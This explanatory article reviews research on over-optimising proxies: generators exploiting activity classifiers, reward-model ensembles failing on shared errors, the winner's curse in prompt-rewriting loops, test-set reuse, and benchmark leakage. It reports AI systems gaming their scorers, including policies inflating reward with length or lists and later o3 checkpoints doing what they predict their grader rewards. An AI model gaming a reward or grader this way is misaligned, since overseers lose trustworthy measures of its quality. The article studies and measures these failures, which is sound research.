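Drug designers use generators that propose molecules and classifiers that predict whether each molecule will act on a chosen protein. Laboratory tests are expensive, so designers use the classifier's score as a proxy for the test result. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, used control scorers to test whether generators exploit these classifiers.

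They took public data on three proteins, EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2, and randomly split each dataset into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules. They trained three random forests per protein. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and its score here is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active.

The optimisation classifier was trained on the first half of the data and guided the generator. The model control was trained on the same half with a different random seed, so it differed only in the random choices made during training. The data control was trained on the other half. If a molecule scores high with the optimisation classifier but not with the model control, the high score depends on quirks of one particular random forest. If it doesn't score high with the data control, the high score may also depend on which molecules were in the first half.

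Renz and colleagues ran three generators ten times on each protein. One mutated and recombined molecules, one was a neural network that wrote molecules as text and kept retraining on its best outputs, and one searched a numerical encoding of molecules. The optimisation score always rose. Both control scores ended up lower than the optimisation score on average, and sometimes they fell during the run. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, the data control score ended up further below the optimisation score than the model control score did. The generated molecules also came to resemble the active molecules in the first half more than those in the second.

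Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting biases specific to the model and its data. They write in the notes to their code that high scores "can overfit to the scoring model". They advise stopping optimisation when the control scores stop rising, which requires reserving half the data for the control.

### Disagreement before any optimisation

This conclusion assumes that a molecule that scores highly on one classifier would normally score highly on the others. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto checked that assumption in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022). Two classifiers can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about which molecules are best.

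They set aside a tenth of each dataset, rebuilt the three classifiers from the rest, and scored the held-out molecules. Few of these scored highly, so they made the held-out set ten times larger by adding close chemical variants. The variants needed no laboratory results, because the aim was only to compare one classifier's score with another's.

The classifiers already disagreed on molecules that no generator had produced. The gap between the optimisation and data-control scores grew with the optimisation score, and among the highest-scoring molecules it averaged about 0.3 for all three proteins. For EGFR, the top molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the optimisation classifier but below 0.2 on the data-control classifier.

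Independent noise would create the same pattern. In the earlier best-of-100 example, the policy is unchanged, yet the winning output would average 3.55 on the optimised scorer and 1.77 on a control scorer with equally large but independent noise.

Langevin and colleagues then estimated how much the optimisation and control scores should differ during optimisation. They divided the range of optimisation scores into 25 bands and recorded the control scores of the held-out molecules in each. At regular points in a generator's run, they drew ten control scores for every new molecule from the band matching its optimisation score. The range containing 95% of these draws is a tolerance interval. If the generated molecules' control scores fell below it, that would mean the two classifiers' scores differed more for these molecules than for ordinary molecules with similar optimisation scores.

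The control scores did not fall below the interval in any of the experiments. The drift towards the first half of the data also matched an existing pattern, since the top-scoring 5% of held-out molecules for EGFR and DRD2 already resembled that half more than the other. Langevin and colleagues conclude that the initial disagreement between classifiers is enough to explain what Renz and colleagues saw, but add that this doesn't rule out exploitation.

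The test was also lenient. The intervals describe individual molecules, whereas the control scores compared with them were averages over a run, and an average can be suspiciously low while staying inside the range for individuals. The datasets were small too:

| Protein | Molecules | Active molecules | Active molecules per training half, after the hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR | 842 | 40 | about 18 |
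| JAK2 | 667 | 140 | about 63 |
| DRD2 | 842 | 59 | about 27 |

Only about four active EGFR molecules would have been left for the held-out set. No held-out EGFR molecule scored above 0.6, so generated molecules that scored above 0.6 had no direct baseline.

Langevin and colleagues use their result to defend the generators, because the fault was in classifiers that had learned too little from the data. But the baseline gap is still selection error, and the result provides no evidence of a further error caused by unfamiliar molecules.

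The disagreement between the two scorers therefore has to be compared with the disagreement expected at the same score before optimisation. Suppose a generator's EGFR molecules average 0.55 on the optimisation classifier, and ordinary molecules with that score average 0.20 on the data control. If the generated molecules also average 0.20 on the data control, the whole gap of 0.35 was to be expected. An average of 0.05 would leave 0.15 unexplained, which would suggest that the generator had reached molecules for which the old relationship between the classifiers no longer held.

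Best-of-n can't change that relationship for a given prompt, because it picks outputs by score alone. Reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms can, since they may favour one kind of high-scoring output over another. A departure from the baseline is therefore better evidence than the gap itself that something beyond simple selection is happening, provided the baseline sample includes enough high-scoring outputs.

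### When the classifiers agree from the start

Langevin and colleagues also ran the generators on two tasks where the classifiers agreed beforehand. For a protein called ALDH1, they paired 128 molecules by similar structure and split each pair between the two halves. For JAK2, they kept the original data but made the forests less sensitive to individual molecules by using 200 trees instead of 100 and requiring at least three training molecules at the end of every branch instead of one. On both tasks, the gap between optimisation and control scores nearly vanished.

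However, Langevin and colleagues also changed the molecules the generators started from. Renz and colleagues had used a random sample of ChEMBL, a large database of molecules, whereas Langevin and colleagues used the held-out molecules of the same dataset. They argue that starting elsewhere builds a distribution shift into the procedure. The repeat therefore reduced both the initial disagreement and the distribution shift, so it can't show which one caused the gap. Running the old and new classifiers from both starting populations would separate their effects.

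Pairing similar molecules also made the control less independent. Two classifiers trained on very similar molecules tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a score is right. On the ALDH1 task, the neural network still generated molecules that no chemist would want as drugs, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds.

### The part of the error a control can't see

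Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, took up the disagreement between these two studies and split the scoring error into two parts. Let f be the predictor trained on the available data, f∞ the predictor that the same method would produce from unlimited data of the same kind, and f* the true property. Averaged over a generator's molecules,

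f − f* = (f − f∞) + (f∞ − f*).

The term f − f∞ comes from the limited sample and from using that sample both to train the generator and to judge it. The term f∞ − f* remains even with unlimited data and tends to grow as the generated molecules become less like the training data, as Ackermann and colleagues describe for reward models.

A control trained on the other half of the data also approximates f∞, so it can expose only the f − f∞ part of the overestimate. Kajino and colleagues measured both parts in a simulation where an existing predictor of drug activity stood in for the truth. They approximated f∞ by training on 100,000 molecules. When f was trained on 128 molecules, the error that remained with unlimited data was about twice as large as the error from the limited sample, so even a control trained on unlimited data of the same kind would have revealed only about a third of the overestimate.

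Kajino and colleagues attribute the visible third mainly to the predictor's small training set, not to the reuse of the data, because the generator learned similar behaviour whatever sample it received. The visible third was therefore not clear evidence of exploitation either.

Real controls are less reliable than this ideal one because the second half of the data has to train another predictor, which makes its own errors. Ordinary machine learning uses a test set only to calculate an average. Kajino and colleagues prove that the resulting bias can shrink as slowly as the bias the control is meant to measure, in proportion to 1/N for N training molecules.

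They recommend the bootstrap instead. It creates new datasets by drawing molecules from the original one with replacement, then trains a predictor and a generator on each. The new and original predictors both rate the new generator's molecules, and the average gap between their ratings estimates the bias from the limited sample. For a dataset of N molecules, the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N². With 1,000 molecules, the bootstrap underestimated the bias, but subtracting the estimate still improved the final figure. The bootstrap can't correct the error that remains with unlimited data.

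### Why agreement between reward models proves little

Developers of language models often combine several reward models into an ensemble, hoping that no output can fool all of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports an early test of this idea. The researchers trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds, so each proxy was equivalent to a model control for the others. They combined the scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

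With best-of-n, taking the lowest score from several reward models or penalising their disagreement prevented over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples. Averaging their scores did not prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

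This suggests that much of the over-optimisation came from errors that varied with the seed. Those errors weren't necessarily on familiar outputs, because the seed can also affect how a reward model judges outputs unlike its training data.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that the source of the reward models matters. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. On summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

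The researchers then used one reward model to pick outputs by best-of-n and scored the winners with the others. Reward models from the same pretrained copy gave the winners lower scores than the model used to pick them, and models from different copies gave much lower scores still. A control that shares its pretraining with the optimised scorer therefore tends to make the gains look too large. Eisenstein and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data but started both from models pretrained on the same data.

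Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to distribution shift. For best-of-n, though, selection alone would make other scorers rate the winners lower than the scorer that picked them, so the gap is ambiguous in the same way as the one Renz and colleagues found. During reinforcement learning, the reward models also agreed less and less on how to rank the policy's outputs. This may be because the outputs were unfamiliar, or because they had become closer in quality and so harder to rank.

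Ensembles of reward models gave better results when their members were pretrained separately. For summaries, best-of-n sampling picked the output with the highest average score from five reward models. When the five were pretrained separately, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's outputs 90% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% when the five came from the same pretrained model, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

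But no ensemble removed the errors that all its members made. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such errors, including these:

- When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers containing lists grew from roughly 8% in the preference data to about 50%.
- When they trained a model to write better summaries, the summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
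- When they trained a model to write factually consistent summaries, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way once outputs move far from the training data. If so, the models can agree perfectly even when distribution shift has made them all wrong. Some of these shared errors may instead exaggerate real patterns, since annotators did slightly prefer longer summaries.

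The best-of-100 example shows how much a shared error can hide. Suppose that each scorer's error has the same variance as before, but that some of it is common to both scorers:

| Share of error variance in common | Optimised score | Control score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Half | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 |
| All | 3.55 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

The optimised scorer overrates the winner by the same amount in every row. The control reveals half of this overestimate when half the error variance is shared, and none of it when all the error variance is shared.

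Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't identify a shared error. If every scorer overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as accurate scorers would give if long answers really were one point better, so no analysis of the scores or of the disagreement between them can distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart requires outside evidence about quality, such as a checked answer, or a further assumption about the errors.

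They also give a formula for how many independent scorers an ensemble is worth. If J scorers have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ).

In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, an unlimited number of scorers would be equivalent to only 1.8. These estimates may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned scorer, and noise in that scorer looks like an error shared by all the others.

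In a separate test on mathematics problems with known answers, they picked the best of 32 answers per problem. Moving from one scorer to an average of five reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's quality by 0.107, on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. The actual quality rose by only 0.028. The ensemble thus gave a more honest estimate but only slightly better choices. (The model that wrote the answers got just 3% of them right, so there were few good answers to choose from.)

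Using scorers from different developers doesn't guarantee independence either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on the average judgement of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The policy collapsed late in training, as it had when it was the only judge of its own answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concludes that ensembles can cancel independent errors but can't correct shared ones.

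### Re-scoring winners on fresh data

When the score is an average over test questions, developers can check a winner without training a second scorer by scoring it again on questions that weren't used to select it. If the new questions come from the same source as the old ones, a drop in the score can't be due to an unfamiliar kind of question, so this test isolates selection error much better than a control scorer does.

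Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, applied this check to language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions of its current instruction. The loop scored them on the same small set of questions in all 20 rounds and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 other questions. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving mathematics problems (GSM8K).

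This is a form of the optimiser's curse, and Hu and Tang calculate its size for a single round on fresh questions. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and e the standard deviation of the noise specific to each candidate's score. The best-scoring of four candidates then has an expected overstatement of

1.03 × e² / √(s² + e²),

where 1.03 is the average maximum of four draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose that the true effects vary by 3 points. With 16 questions, e might be about 5.6 points, which gives an overstatement of 5.1 points. With 256 questions, e falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement to 0.6. The bias among versions that a loop actually keeps can be larger, because a harmful rewrite survives only if its score was lucky. After the first round, most rewrites were harmful.

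In Hu and Tang's pre-registered main study, the final instruction's score on the questions used to select it exceeded its true accuracy by 13 to 20 points when there were 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when there were 256. When a newer model started from an already good instruction, the 16-question loops showed gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77.

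GEPA, a widely used tool for improving prompts, had the same problem. With 16 validation questions, its average gains were as follows:

| Task | Gain on the validation questions | Gain on 600 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation questions, the two measures differed by at most 3 points. GEPA tested far fewer candidates with this larger set because each one used more of the budget, but the larger set's advantage remained when the researchers let GEPA search for longer.

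A second check didn't lead to better instructions. Hu and Tang tried choosing a winning instruction on half the selection questions and keeping it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. These loops ended 1.6 points below the simple ones on average, a difference small enough to be chance. The confirming questions stop being fresh once the loop has used them to decide what to keep. A control scorer likewise loses its independence if developers repeatedly use it to choose between policies.

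Fresh questions worked better as a final measurement. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-question loop uses on its candidates. The fresh scores removed the average bias from the estimated gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, and measuring an improvement of a few points would take several hundred fresh questions.

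## Does a lower score on a new test set mean the old test was over-optimised?

A lower score on a new test set does not by itself mean that researchers over-optimised the old one, because the new questions may be harder. For image classifiers, differences between the old and new images explain most of the drop, and a similar study of reading comprehension found no over-optimisation. Language models are harder to judge because test questions can leak into their training data.

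A test set is a proxy. Developers want a model that is accurate across all the inputs it might receive, but they can only measure its accuracy on a sample. If they choose designs and settings by their scores on that sample, they also select for luck with those examples. The loops that Hu and Tang studied repeated this selection for 20 rounds, and a whole research field does so for years on a popular benchmark.

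### Splitting the drop into three gaps

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between two test scores into three parts. Let A_old and A_new be a model's accuracy on the old and new test sets, and let P_old and P_new be its accuracy on the whole populations from which those sets came. Then

A_old − A_new = (A_old − P_old) + (P_old − P_new) + (P_new − A_new).

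The first part, the adaptivity gap, is a selection error. It is the amount by which the old score overstates the model's accuracy on the old population because developers used the old test set to make choices. The second, the distribution gap, is the effect on accuracy of an external shift between the two populations. The third, the generalisation gap, comes from chance in drawing the new sample. Nobody used the new set to develop the models, so ordinary statistics apply, and with 10,000 images this gap is unlikely to exceed one percentage point.

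The scores of a single model can't separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. Several standard image classifiers scored about 93% on a benchmark called CIFAR-10 and about 85% on a rebuilt version. How much of the drop came from each gap depends on their accuracy on the population the original test images were drawn from, which nobody can observe. If that accuracy was 85%, the whole drop came from adaptivity, and if it was 93%, the whole drop came from the new images.

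Comparing a series of models gives more information than testing one. Later models should have larger adaptivity gaps because they build on designs that researchers picked using the same test set. If researchers were over-optimising the test, scores on the old set would keep rising while scores on the new set levelled off.

### The rebuilt image tests

CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each from the original sources, following the original instructions. For the first version of the new CIFAR-10 set, described in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), they also matched the mix of subjects within each class, such as the share of aeroplanes that are stealth bombers. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

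Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
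| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (older network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The ranking of the models hardly changed. A straight line also predicted the new accuracy well from the old, with a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 on ImageNet (1.07 to 1.19). Each point gained on the old test set went with more than one point on the new one. From ResNet-110 to the best network, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on the old CIFAR-10 images and 10.3 on the new ones. Over-optimisation would have the opposite effect, because gains from tuning to the old images would not carry over to new ones.

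The size of the drop is also evidence against selection error. At 93.5% accuracy, a score on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.25 points, so picking the best of a million equally good, independent classifiers would overstate accuracy by only about 1.2 points. Training on the test images could inflate the score far more, but picking the luckiest of many finished models can't explain an 8-point drop. When Recht and colleagues retuned the models' settings for the new images, they recovered only about 0.6 points.

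### How much a slope above 1 proves

A harder test can produce a slope above 1 on its own. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two. On the scale of a standard normal distribution, an accuracy of 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, every classifier drops by the same distance on that scale.

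The CIFAR-10 results in the table fit this closely, with drops of 0.45, 0.47 and 0.45 for the three models. In percentage points, the same shift lowers a weaker classifier's accuracy more, because more images are borderline for it. That is enough to make the slope greater than 1.

A slope above 1 therefore doesn't rule out some over-optimisation. Suppose half a point of the best network's 98.4% came from tuning to the old images. With the same shift in difficulty, it would have scored about 94.4% on the new set. It would still have gained 9 points over ResNet-110 on the new images, compared with 5 on the old. The stronger evidence against over-optimisation is that the converted drop didn't grow as accuracy rose. On ImageNet, though, it grew slightly, from 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for the best network. Mild over-optimisation could cause that, but so could a new set whose images vary more in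 difficulty.

Recht and colleagues point out that their method would also miss test-set reuse that inflated every model's score by the same amount, because neither the ranking nor the slope would change. That would be selection error without over-optimisation, since improvements on the old test would still be real. To detect it, someone would have to collect one large dataset, split it at random into two test sets, and keep one hidden for years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden set for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

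They suggest two reasons why years of reusing the test set did so little harm. Researchers may, in effect, have used it only to check whether a new model beat the previous best, which limits how much they can learn about individual images. Or standard training methods may produce models so similar that choosing the highest scorer did little to favour lucky ones. Their data don't support one explanation over the other.

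### A selection error in the new test set

Direct evidence for a distribution gap came from the way the new ImageNet images were chosen. Annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked at grids of candidate photographs and selected those that showed a given object. The share of annotators who select an image is its selection frequency, and images with a high one tend to be easy to recognise. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates:

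| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old set's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies available | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly as much as all the progress among the tested networks that came after AlexNet. The main results use the first rule because its images seemed closest to the old ones, whose average frequency was 71%.

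Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that this match was not real. Only about ten annotators had judged each candidate, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The candidates came from a pool containing many poor images, whereas the old test set had already passed a quality filter. If a candidate and an old image both had a measured frequency of 75%, the candidate's was more likely to be too high by chance.

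Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will also land heads every time, and only flipping them again will reveal the difference. The optimiser's curse affected how the new test set was built.

They therefore measured the frequencies again, with 40 annotators per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new images were harder to recognise. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this and for the remaining noise in their own measurements, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5, so most of the apparent drop came from how the new images were selected.

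The correction also weakens the argument from the slope, which fell from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09) in their data. A slope of 1 still shows no levelling off, but the interval now includes values slightly below 1.

The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptivity or from some other difference between the images. The old images had passed two rounds of annotation, years apart and perhaps by slightly different standards, while the new ones had passed only one. Differences between annotators, which the correction ignores, may also account for some of the gap. So 3.6 points is a rough upper limit on ImageNet's adaptivity gap, unless the new images were easier in some way that nobody measured.

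### The same question for reading comprehension

SQuAD is a benchmark in which a model reads a passage and answers questions by picking out words from it. Its main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and measures the overlap between the chosen words and the correct ones. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) applied the three-gap split to more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard.

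They used the same procedure to build four new test sets, one from Wikipedia, the source of the original, and three from other kinds of text. For a human comparison, members of the research team answered about 1,000 questions from each set after practising on 500.

| Source of the new test set | Average difference for models | Drop for people |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
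| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

A model's adaptivity gap is the same in every row, because it depends only on the old test set and the old population. The extra 16 points lost on Amazon reviews compared with Wikipedia must therefore come from the change of text. People's scores fell only slightly more on Amazon reviews than on Wikipedia, so the questions hadn't become harder for everyone.

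The results on new Wikipedia articles are the ones that test for over-optimisation. The slope there was 0.92, slightly below 1. XLNet, the best model, fell 2.7 points from 95.1, while a much older model lost 0.7. People also fell 2.7 points from 95.1, though they had not been tuned to the old test, so the new questions probably leave less room for a near-perfect score. Without the human comparison, the apparent diminishing returns might have been mistaken for mild over-optimisation.

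Another comparison needs no new test set. SQuAD has a public development set, which researchers use heavily to choose between models, and a hidden test set from the original data collection. If this heavy use had led to over-optimisation, development scores would have exceeded test scores by more in the better models. The two scores matched closely, with a slope of 0.97, except for three models whose developers had trained them directly on the development set. The comparison can therefore detect strong adaptation, which makes the lack of any sign of it in the other models more convincing.

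### When test questions leak into training

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may contain the test questions and their answers. This leakage adds to the adaptivity gap even if nobody was trying to raise the score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes leakage from tuning to the benchmark, in which developers don't use the test questions but train on similar ones, copy the answer format or guess what the grader rewards.

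A model that has memorised the old questions should score lower on new questions of the same kind. But if its developers trained it on thousands of similar questions, it may do equally well on both, because it has really improved at that kind of question. A drop in performance then appears only on the broader task that the benchmark was supposed to represent. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls this leakage of the distribution instead of the item, and notes that searching the training data for copied text can't detect it. Such a search also misses newly written questions whose answers became public before the model's training ended.

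Experiments with deliberate leakage show how much it can distort scores. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on nine public test sets at a time. These models could score well on leaderboards without generalising to a tenth test set. *Gaperon* (2025) leaked whole test sets into the late stages of its models' training, which substantially changed their final scores. The paper considers leakage this intense unlikely in ordinary training data.

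### Fresh questions

The most careful test with fresh questions concerns GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. They matched the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers, then checked the difficulty in several ways:

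- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would succeed 20% of the time.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
- Two language models trained before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets, although such early models probably solved too few problems for this to be a sensitive check.

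These checks make it unlikely that harder questions explain lower scores. Accuracy still fell by up to 8 points, and nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether leakage caused the drops by calculating the probability each model assigned to the text of the old test questions. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on. Models with larger drops tended to assign higher probabilities to the old questions, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

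The exceptions suggest that leakage wasn't the only cause. Math-Shepherd, a model trained by reinforcement learning against a learned scorer of reasoning steps, had one of the largest drops but assigned the old questions relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about the correct reasoning reached the model through the scorer. Llemma did about equally well on the old and new problems, even though its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data. Some developers may also have chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores, or trained on data that resembled the old problems more than the new ones.

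A model's score can hold steady on the new test even if the old test leaked into its training data, because a model that can solve a problem unaided gains nothing from having seen it before. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation for the leading models, because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and the company is unlikely to have protected only that model from leakage.

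Annual competitions supply new questions that nobody has to write in imitation of the old ones, but their difficulty varies from year to year. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used the contestants' results to correct for this. They compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and drew a line showing how contestants at each percentile scored in the two years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than the line predicted, and one scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less well-known competition.

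AIME has only 30 problems, so a gap of 10 to 20 points is three to six problems. The correction also works only if whatever makes a problem hard for people makes it equally hard for models. The comparison with HMMT can't separate leakage from tuning, because a famous competition is more likely both to appear in training data and to guide developers' choices. New questions may also resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of the 2025 AIME problems already online.

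The same group now writes new questions every month from recent research papers, partly because models had mastered the competitions. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report that a model's results on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent. Leakage could have helped only with the earlier editions, so it seems to have had little effect. The comparison can't detect tuning to this style of question, because such tuning would raise scores on both sets of editions.

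### Private questions

Some benchmark developers publish part of their questions and keep the rest private. This comes close to the hidden test set that Recht and colleagues wanted, because both parts come from the same effort and should differ little in difficulty. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, compared 47 model configurations on its two parts. The estimated abilities correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public questions. In *GreekMMLU* (2026), a test of knowledge in Greek, the correlations were above 0.98.

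A high correlation alone can't rule out inflation, since it would stay high even if every model gained five points from public questions. *GIM* provides a better check, because the typical difference between a model's two estimates was smaller than their margin of error. But these comparisons came out with the benchmarks, when few models could have trained on the published questions as a set, so they are most useful as baselines. If later models do better on the public questions than on the private ones, the difference won't be due to harder private questions.

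### Looking for memorised answers

Another approach is to look for the memorised material itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applied it to agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, and to base models, which have had only the first stage of training.

The study first made small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. Success rates fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These drops are consistent with the models being tuned to familiar tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder, and comparing success rates before and after the changes can't distinguish between these explanations.

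The researchers then checked whether an agent's reasoning mentioned rules that appeared only in a task's hidden grading code. During normal work, Kimi K3.1 Pro did this on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. Harder questions can't explain this, but informed guessing might explain some of it. In one case the hidden rules were the permitted ranges of four singing voices, which many music textbooks contain. In an earlier study, Schaeffer and Räuker ran a stronger test by editing a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the related model Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

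The clearest evidence of leakage came from base models. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. One reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. The study counted a question as leaked only if the whole question and its reference answer matched the original.

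By this measure, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had memorised 80.1% of GSM8K, compared with 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This method uses no new test set, so a distribution gap can't affect the result.

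The adjusted scores exaggerate the effect of leakage, though, because they give no credit for questions that the model could have solved anyway. The published figures also allow one to calculate ERNIE's accuracy on the questions that it did not reproduce:

| Benchmark | Questions reproduced | Original score | Score with those marked wrong | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (six problems) |
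| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

On GSM8K, ERNIE answered about 92% of the reproduced problems correctly and 86% of the others. This 6-point gap is much smaller than the adjusted score suggests. But it may understate the effect of leakage, since a model can train on a question without reproducing it word for word, and some of the remaining 20% of problems probably leaked too. Fresh problems would give a better estimate, but GSM1k's may no longer be fresh. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish them by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on them.

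## Does training harder on a proxy cause failures on new inputs?

Training harder on a proxy probably causes some failures on new inputs, but most of the evidence is indirect because few studies test the same checkpoints on both familiar and new inputs. The clearest evidence that more training makes these failures worse is that later checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model were more likely to do whatever they predicted their grader would reward.

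The unfamiliar inputs here are ones that the trained policy encounters in use, not ones that reach the scorer.

### Separating the reward from the inputs

When a trained policy fails, its training reward may have been wrong, its inputs may differ from those it trained on, or both. Crossing the two possibilities gives four cases:

| Training reward | Familiar test inputs | New test inputs |
|---|---|---|
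| Right | Baseline, with only the ordinary limits of learning | Shift error without a wrong reward |
| Wrong | Over-optimisation without external shift | Both problems, plus any interaction between them |

Suppose a policy trained on the right reward scores 90 on familiar inputs and 80 on new ones, and a policy trained on the wrong reward scores 70 on familiar inputs. If the harms from the wrong reward and the new inputs simply add up, the second policy should also lose 10 points on new inputs and score 60. If it scores 40, the wrong reward has also made the policy worse at coping with the shift.

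New inputs are often more difficult as well as unfamiliar, which was the problem with the rebuilt test sets. This design accounts for the difficulty because the policy trained on the right reward faces the same inputs. To find out whether training harder makes the failures worse, researchers would also have to measure all four cases at several checkpoints. None of the studies below does all of this, but each does part of it.

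### Right reward, new inputs

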